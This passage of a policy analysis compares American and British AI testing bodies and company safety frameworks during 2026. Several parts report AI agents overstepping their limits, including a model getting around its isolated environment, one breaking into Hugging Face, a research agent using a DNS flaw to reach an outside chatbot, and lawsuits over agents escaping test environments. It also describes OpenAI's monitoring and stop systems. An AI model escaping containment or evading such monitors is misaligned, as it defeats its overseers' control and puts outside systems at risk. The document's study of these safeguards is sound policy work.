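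The American and British bodies have both dropped the word "safety" from their names, and neither has gained the power to require developers to provide a model. They have otherwise diverged. Because both faced the same shocks in 2026, the differences between them help show which changes the shocks caused.

### The American institute before the shocks

In its first full year, the American institute did roughly what its founders had planned. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results.

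President Trump revoked the executive order behind the US AI Safety Institute on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. By Carpenter and Lewis's figures, the institute faced a higher risk of closure, but it survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie attributes its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Industry had a reason to support it, since companies may prefer one federal tester whose requests are voluntary to several regulators that can compel them.

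Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found the announcement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick said the centre would uphold national security standards but that these standards would not limit innovators.

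The published work changed more than the announcement suggested. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, later singled out two model evaluations from after the renaming for praise, and both concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST published them on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. They were useful because American businesses can download DeepSeek's models and needed to know about their security flaws, but they did not cover the models that most Americans use. The American centre was therefore partly repurposed by the end of 2025, before any shock, and a change of government is the obvious explanation.

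### Executive Order 14409

After the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June, which deals with models' hacking ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls it a slimmed-down order that asks developers to submit models for voluntary review but does not require testing.

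According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. None of the three officials is from Lutnick's Commerce Department, the centre's parent.

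Once a model is covered, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so they can repair their own systems. Because the scheme is voluntary, if testing produced an alarming result, officials could warn the company but could not use the scheme to stop it from going ahead.

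The threshold is secret, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model will qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps write the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although the chosen firms get the most capable models first.

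Liu's remedy is for federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security engineering centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards, and for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would add time and expense but thinks this manageable, because the research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense.

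The research centres would be independent of the AI companies, which is the advantage Liu stresses, but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres, and one of the four Liu names, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA. The centres could catch technical errors, but they would be less likely to say publicly that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

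There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A company that knows the questions can train its model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network is a guide for anyone who wants to repeat it. The NSA also has far more expertise in hacking than a standards agency. None of this requires secrecy about the rules, such as who may be a trusted partner or what happens after a worrying result.

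The order took little away from the centre on paper. The centre is still mandated to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, and cybersecurity comes first in NIST's list of risks. But the government now does its most important work on that risk in a classified process under other officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre still plays a role in the testing framework, so it has been only partly bypassed. Higgs's ratchet could strengthen the state in this way without strengthening the institute.

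The officials finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that talks on the next steps were under way. CBS News found in September that the White House had still not released the framework. Such secrecy particularly weakens a voluntary scheme, because customers and rivals cannot punish a company for breaking an agreement they have never seen.

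### The halt in published evaluations

On 9 June, a week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre as national security concerns grew. Budd's letter of 26 June cited reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

Senator Budd did not oppose the order. Budd supported the NSA's part in it and agreed that hostile states might steal or sabotage American models, but objected to the centre's tests going unpublished. Published tests help other researchers, Budd argued, and the centre had used them to compare Chinese models with American ones in public and to expose security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd's letter asks the administration to let the NSA and the centre work together and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

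These arguments are more about competition with China than public safety, which may have made them easier for a Republican to make to a Republican White House. They also suggest a sensible division of labour, with the NSA running the secret tests and the centre publishing what it safely could. Budd's letter came two months before Congress began asking questions in August.

The halt does not seem to have been total. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. Either the order exempted Chinese models or officials did not apply it strictly. If there was an exemption, the public can still read the centre's view of foreign models but has lost its view of American ones. That would be odd for a body whose founders wanted it to examine the most advanced models, most of which are American.

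### Three heads, a third name and a line to the White House

The centre had three heads in about four months. The first lasted only days in April 2026, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and ABC News reported that he still held both posts in November. Fall's departure became public four days after Hugging Face announced its breach, but the dates alone do not show that the two events were connected.

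The centre took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between 29 September and 12 October 2026, most likely within a few days of the president's order on terminology. That order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dates from 29 September. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) carried the new term after an edit on 30 September, and Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October.

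This renaming, unlike the one in 2025, changed almost nothing else. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The centre's first task has almost the same wording as the version reproduced in 2025 by SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, but with "SI" in place of "AI". The president chose the term after an online poll of followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

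Changes in who oversees the centre have probably mattered more than changes to its name. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. The informal reporting line that came to light in November may be a later stage of the same arrangement or a looser version of the planned transfer.

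The move towards the White House dates from April, six months before October and three months before the Hugging Face breach, so the summer's incidents cannot have started it, though they may have hurried it along. Mythos and the director's dismissal also came in April, so it is hard to say whether a shock, a quarrel over personnel or ambition prompted Lutnick's invitation. Budd knew by June who was making the decisions. The letter went to Cairncross and Kratsios, and Lutnick was among those copied.

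The officials around the centre also changed. On 4 October Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would head a new group that included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent is also one of the three officials in charge of the classified tests. The people who now coordinate American AI policy mostly work on intelligence, security and finance.

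The table applies the before-and-after test to the American centre.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Evaluate the risks of the most advanced models | Also assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation | Same text, while other agencies lead the classified tests of hacking ability |
| Legal power | None | None | None |
| Budget | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
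| Independence | Own director, within NIST | Within NIST | NIST's head is acting director, and staff answer informally to the White House |
| Publication | Results for American models | Results for Chinese models | Reports on the safety of particular models have stopped |

### Does closeness to the White House help?

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy. The argument is reasonable, because if a model turns out to be dangerous, officials may have a few days to persuade a company to hold it back, and a small office within a department's standards agency has little chance of reaching the president in time. The Office of Thrift Supervision showed how little findings can achieve by themselves, and a tester with direct access to someone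 powerful is less likely to be ignored.

Supporters also hope the centre will get more money, and OpenAI had asked policymakers by August to provide it. In November, about seven months after the White House began helping to run the centre, its budget was still $10 million a year. Congress sets budgets slowly, so an increase may still come, but there is no evidence of one yet.

Critics who fear that findings will be altered or muted can point out that the administration has an interest in how the results look. It negotiated the September accord with the same companies, and the centre's mandate includes American "dominance" of international standards. Informal communication makes such interference harder to detect, since a phone call asking for a milder sentence leaves no record.

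The "scary memos" behind the NSA's secret wiretapping programme show how such pressure can work. Everyone knew which conclusion the programme needed, so nobody had to order the analysts to lie. The centre could face pressure in either direction, because a White House would prefer reassuring reports if it wanted to promote American models and alarming ones if it wanted new powers over them.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, so the centre does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. However, the reports are no longer public, so outsiders could not tell if someone did. Publication stopped about two months after the White House became involved, which is suggestive, but the new classified process would explain it equally well.

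The disagreement is partly about whom the centre should serve. Its founders wanted it to inform the president as well as companies, customers, researchers and Congress. Moving closer probably makes it more useful to the president, but the other groups are better served by an ignored centre that publishes everything than by a better-connected one that publishes nothing.

After Three Mile Island, President Carter borrowed Harold Denton from the NRC without absorbing the commission, which kept its staff, legal powers and public role. The American AI centre could lend people to the White House in the same way, but it would have less protection. The NRC had a statute and Senate-confirmed commissioners, while the centre has an acting director with another job.

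### The British institute

Britain's institute began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It relied on companies' promises for access to models, and in April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had still not let it test models before release.

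The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. After it won, the King's Speech that July said the government intended to legislate. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the autumn that the law would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The government then postponed the bill repeatedly, and the plan lapsed in a calm period, even though the government had a clear mandate, a large parliamentary majority and a prepared idea for the law.

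On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. There had been no AI accident, and Labour had been in office for seven months. The government said it was responding to national security risks. Many observers noted that Trump had returned to office less than four weeks earlier and that British ministers wanted good relations with Washington. Both explanations may be right. The change narrowed the institute's work more than it redirected it, because the institute continued its main task of testing the most advanced models.

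In 2026 the British government abolished the institute's parent department. The most recent official description of the institute's work is *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the Cabinet Office issued on 12 October jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. The word "Digital" has returned to the culture department's name, which suggests that some of the abolished department's work went there. The announcement lists the institute as a separate body with no parent, and a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider effort. So the British institute, too, now works closely with the centre of government, but through a published arrangement between named organisations.

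The British institute still has no legal right of access to models. The October announcement says it is testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that access is negotiated. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, urged companies not to release systems they could not control, which would not be necessary if he had the power to block a release. The reference to the American government suggests that the institute also depends on Washington. Most of the models it wants to test come from American companies, and if Washington reserved early access for its own agencies, British testers might have to wait.

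The announcement did respond to the shock. It followed Hugging Face's disclosure by three months and Albanese's statement on Medicare by less than three weeks, and it covers several of the same problems:

- The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
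- Ministers will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect services such as hospitals against loss of control of AI.
- They will look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses.

The proposals so far are mostly about reporting and resilience, and none would give the institute a right of access to models. Under Kingdon's theory, one would expect the old plan for a testing law to return when the policy window opened. Ministers may have used a cyber bill instead because it was already moving through Parliament, whereas a testing law would need a new bill.

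The clearest difference between the British institute and the American centre is that the British one still publishes its results. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that the models faced no active defenders, that their safeguards were off, and that a setup mistake had given them extra access at the start, so readers can judge how alarming the result is. The American government measures the same kind of ability in the same companies' models but keeps the results to itself. Britain's practice weakens the argument that testers must keep results secret to avoid danger, since the institute described the outcome without giving instructions for an attack.

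An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access is limited in what it can publish. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes a body that keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but treads "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the institute criticised a developer harshly, it might find the next model harder to obtain. If it became a regulator, it might lose the informal cooperation that now gives it access, and would then need Parliament to grant it a legal right of access instead.

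### The EU, Australia and the international network

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British bodies lack. The European Commission set it up in early 2024, and the AI Act allowed the Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand access to these models to evaluate them, appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations, and fine developers that refuse.

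Legislators had chosen that date two years earlier, but it fell 17 days after Hugging Face announced its breach. Anyone who compared the Office's powers in June and September might wrongly conclude that the breach caused their sharp growth. The case is a good argument for writing powers into law during calm periods with a fixed start date. It does not yet show how the Office behaves under pressure, because the Office has had the powers for only four months.

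Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, less than a year before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Officials left the institute out of the first nine days of their response. The government has since promised a safety regulator, which would strengthen government work on AI safety. Its effect on the institute depends on whether the regulator absorbs it, relies on its tests or hires its own testing staff.

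The institutes also have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU. In December 2025 it dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Governments made these changes before any AI accident had happened, and before the incidents of 2026 gave them a reason to use the word again.

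### Which changes followed a shock

| Date | Change | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain renames and narrows its institute | Ministers' turn towards national security |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute and changes its mandate | A new president |
| April 2026 | Two White House officials begin to co-manage the American centre | Unclear; Mythos appeared in the same month |
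| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and the reported halt in publishing | Alarm at new models' hacking ability |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers | A date set by law in 2024 |
| September–October 2026 | The American centre gets its third name | The president's choice of words |
| October 2026 | Britain begins planning for incidents with AI agents | The summer's incidents |
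| November 2026 | Australia promises a safety regulator | The Medicare breach |

The changes that followed a shock mostly expanded governments' role in AI, but their effect on the testing bodies varied. Britain's testing body kept its role and took on planning for incidents. The American centre kept its mandate and budget, but the NSA took the lead on the risk that had caused the alarm.

The shock alone cannot explain this difference, since both countries had the same one. The lack of a statute, which is so important for American agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data, cannot explain it either, because the British institute has none. Britain also has a powerful signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. Its ministers could have handed over the testing of hacking ability as Trump did, but they had the institute and GCHQ work together.

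Who was in office probably mattered most. The American centre had already lost its first director and part of its original purpose to a change of government, and its head had just been dismissed when the shock of April 2026 came. Size may also have mattered. The British institute had about eight times the money, so it could build elaborate test networks and hire specialists to run them, and ministers could already ask it what the new models could do. Debre and Dijkstra found that international organisations with large staffs were more likely to survive, and here the institute with the larger budget kept its work. Two institutes are too few to separate the effect of money from that of politics, especially since a government that values a testing body is also more likely to pay for it.

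## Company safety commitments under pressure

Government testers in Washington and London see new models before release because developers let them. AI companies first promised this access publicly, as one of several commitments they have made since 2023. The commitments also cover companies' internal work, which outsiders see very little of, and a company can withdraw any of them on its own. In 2026, two of the largest developers changed how they treat their commitments. Anthropic did so in February, before the year's first shock, and OpenAI began doing so in July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

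### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Other commitments covered marking AI-made content and publishing what a system can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The text included no penalties and assigned no one to check compliance. The companies meant the commitments to last until laws covering much the same issues took effect.

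In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made stronger safety commitments than any earlier voluntary ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

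The frameworks are slightly older. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and the first pilot to September of that year, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee decisions.

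Companies did fairly well at keeping their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found twelve published frameworks, so at least four signatories had none. It compares the twelve on 65 weighted criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also reports that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

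OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in California and the European Union. The company says it will keep the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework therefore sets a minimum that OpenAI cannot drop at will, but everything above it is still voluntary.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

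Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has the most detailed such clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

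Anthropic's shorter clause, from October 2024, required the company, if it lowered a safeguard for this reason, to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Suppose two careful companies each have safeguards worth 8 on some scale, and a third releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 3. Under OpenAI's clause, each careful company could drop to 4. The least careful developer at the frontier would in effect set the minimum for the others, even if it had never promised anything. OpenAI's first condition limits this, because going from 8 to 4 might well increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it would.

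The public announcement is the best feature of the clause, since outsiders would at least know that the rules had changed. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in 2026. Rivals' internal safeguards are hard to inspect, so OpenAI may find it difficult to meet the requirement for rigorous confirmation. That would make the clause less dangerous than it looks.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists two revisions in the first half of 2025. The 31 March version clarified the thresholds beyond ASL-3. The 14 May version loosened the ASL-3 security requirement, which no longer covered theft of the model weights by certain employees with legitimate access.

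Eight days after the May revision, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it kept its promise by erring on the side of caution. Still, the timing of the revision shows how a company can adjust a standard just before having to meet it.

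Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. It dropped Anthropic's commitment to hold back more capable models until it had the matching safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

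Anthropic also took on new obligations. It now publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, and gives some of those reports to outside reviewers. Supporters can say that the old promise was unrealistic, because some safeguards, such as security against a determined state, may be beyond any single company. They can add that a frank policy is better than one the company would quietly break. Critics can object that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that the new condition on leading the race lets Anthropic avoid it. Anthropic would never have to stop while in second place, and if it were in first, it would have a motive to call the race close.

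The revision came in a calm period, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. No accident had happened and no government had demanded a change, but according to Kaplan, competition was enough to prompt it.

The new version faced its first serious test in November 2026. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. In an amended filing for its planned share sale, dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

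To its credit, Anthropic declared the threshold met early. Versions of its policy before 2026 would have required it to hold back if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. The current version mainly requires it to explain the risk and what it is doing about it. The filing adds some legal force to the explanation because American investors can sue over false statements in such documents, but they cannot use it to make the company slow down.

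### OpenAI and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards such a model would need. Under the framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified them, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

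On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*.

On a narrow reading, OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and the company specified some within days, so work that met them could go on. On a broader reading, the promise was to stop until somebody had settled, in advance and in writing, what would be safe enough, but OpenAI wrote the standard under time pressure, for a model it already had and wanted to release. Outsiders cannot compare the standard with the original intention, because OpenAI never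 defined that intention in the 2025 text.

OpenAI did not update the framework in time, although it had almost sixteen months. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the document no longer suited the systems it was building. The company was still working on a replacement at the end of September, and still using the old levels to rate new models in mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, also has a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

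### Five pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times. The main account is its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), and the table adds the pauses before and after it. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Why | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in July | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | The model had got around the limits of its isolated environment | OpenAI restored access some weeks later |
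| July | Research runs in which top models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | Staff cleared each kind of work separately under new controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security requirements | The possible Critical rating | Teams moved the work to hardened systems |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The breach and the Astra results | OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
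| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Engineers added blocks in two independent layers |

These pauses were expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a less expensive measure. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

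OpenAI introduced the new monitoring because of earlier failures. It admitted that it had not monitored all training and test runs in which models used tools. According to Constantin, it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face either, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities help little if the company misjudges which models are near them.

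The September pause shows how the new system works. A research agent whose task involved searching for information found a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. That was far better than in July, when staff did not know for several days what their models were doing.

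It was also slower than the company's own rule allowed. In August OpenAI had written that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical boundary was false. Unless the system gave this alert a lower priority, OpenAI missed this standard by about two hours, a month after announcing it.

Nobody outside the company decided when a pause should end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety researchers, looked for published criteria for resuming work and found no numbers or solid framework, only recurring phrases such as reducing risk "to an acceptable level". The main exception was the security of model weights, where companies can refer to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. One proposal would require more evidence to resume work than to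 stop it, but does not define how much would be enough for each kind of danger.

OpenAI gave some practical conditions for resuming, such as moving work to stronger isolation, but did not say what result would have made it stop for longer. This gap matters because a company that has stopped loses money every day, so the pressure to resume grows while the evidence for resuming may not.

### Safety cases and a stop button

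On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those regulators use for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring surprises. That caution is sensible, but treating safety cases as an aspiration does not commit the company to much.

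OpenAI described more concrete arrangements on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Moving to employee use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

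OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. If Control Room itself fails, the most capable research models stop too. The stop acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if researchers forgot to build one into their programs. This is a better safeguard than a written promise to halt, because it makes halting quick and easy. But it relies on OpenAI's own staff to give the order. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

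According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because their safety work was unfinished. On the day of the November document, the site reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, some of what OpenAI now does voluntarily could become compulsory.

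### The preparedness team and the dismissed researchers

Two disputes concern the people responsible for carrying out the framework. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the breach. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

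The two accounts agree that responsibility sits with senior staff in several subjects, and differ mainly on whether that arrangement is still a team. The work evidently continued, because OpenAI assessed Astra in early August. OpenAI may have lost a single group that could see every risk at once, though a common head of safety provides some of that overview.

The dismissals are harder to assess. On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the group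 OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said which information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The effect on other employees may matter more than which account is right. OpenAI's framework relies on staff to report violations, and its disclosure policy lets any employee suggest that the company publish an incident. If staff now fear that they could lose their jobs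 for talking to an outside evaluator, they will report fewer violations and suggest fewer incidents for publication.

There is some evidence on the other side. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, publishing findings and talking with employees. A company that wanted to keep METR out would be unlikely to do this, but the arrangement does not rule out the researchers' narrower fear that employees will be more careful about what they tell METR.

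### What enforces the White House accord

When Trump and the companies signed the accord on 29 September, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. The accord's internal controls, outside audits and board committees resemble large companies' financial checks. Rugaber and colleagues note that some signatories were already doing part of this. OpenAI, for instance, had a board committee on safety and security, so it could meet the committee provision without changing anything.

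The accord has no enforcement mechanism in the usual sense. Trump relied on the companies' own interests, telling reporters that "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. But companies cannot police each other without information. The published terms send each auditor's reports to the company's own board and do not provide for rivals, the government or customers to see them. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, every utility's chief executive saw every plant's grade, and a regulator could close a plant.

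The threat of a law could also enforce the accord, which mentions that possibility. Trump weakened the threat the day he signed by promising never to stifle AI's growth. Critics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues doubted that self-policing would work. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thought the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as the models improved.

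Little has visibly followed the accord. Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, may be the result, but by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. OpenAI's embedded assessors are the closest thing to an outside audit since the signing, though OpenAI may not regard them as the accord's auditor.

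Government pressure may have done as much as formal promises. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer. Companies can legally refuse such a request, but one that hopes for government contracts or fears regulation may find it hard to do so.

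### The antitrust suit and joint slowdowns

If one company's restraint only helps its rivals, the natural remedy is to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading firms to do so, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted safety measures to have time to catch up, according to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*. But the industry was divided, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta playing down the danger.

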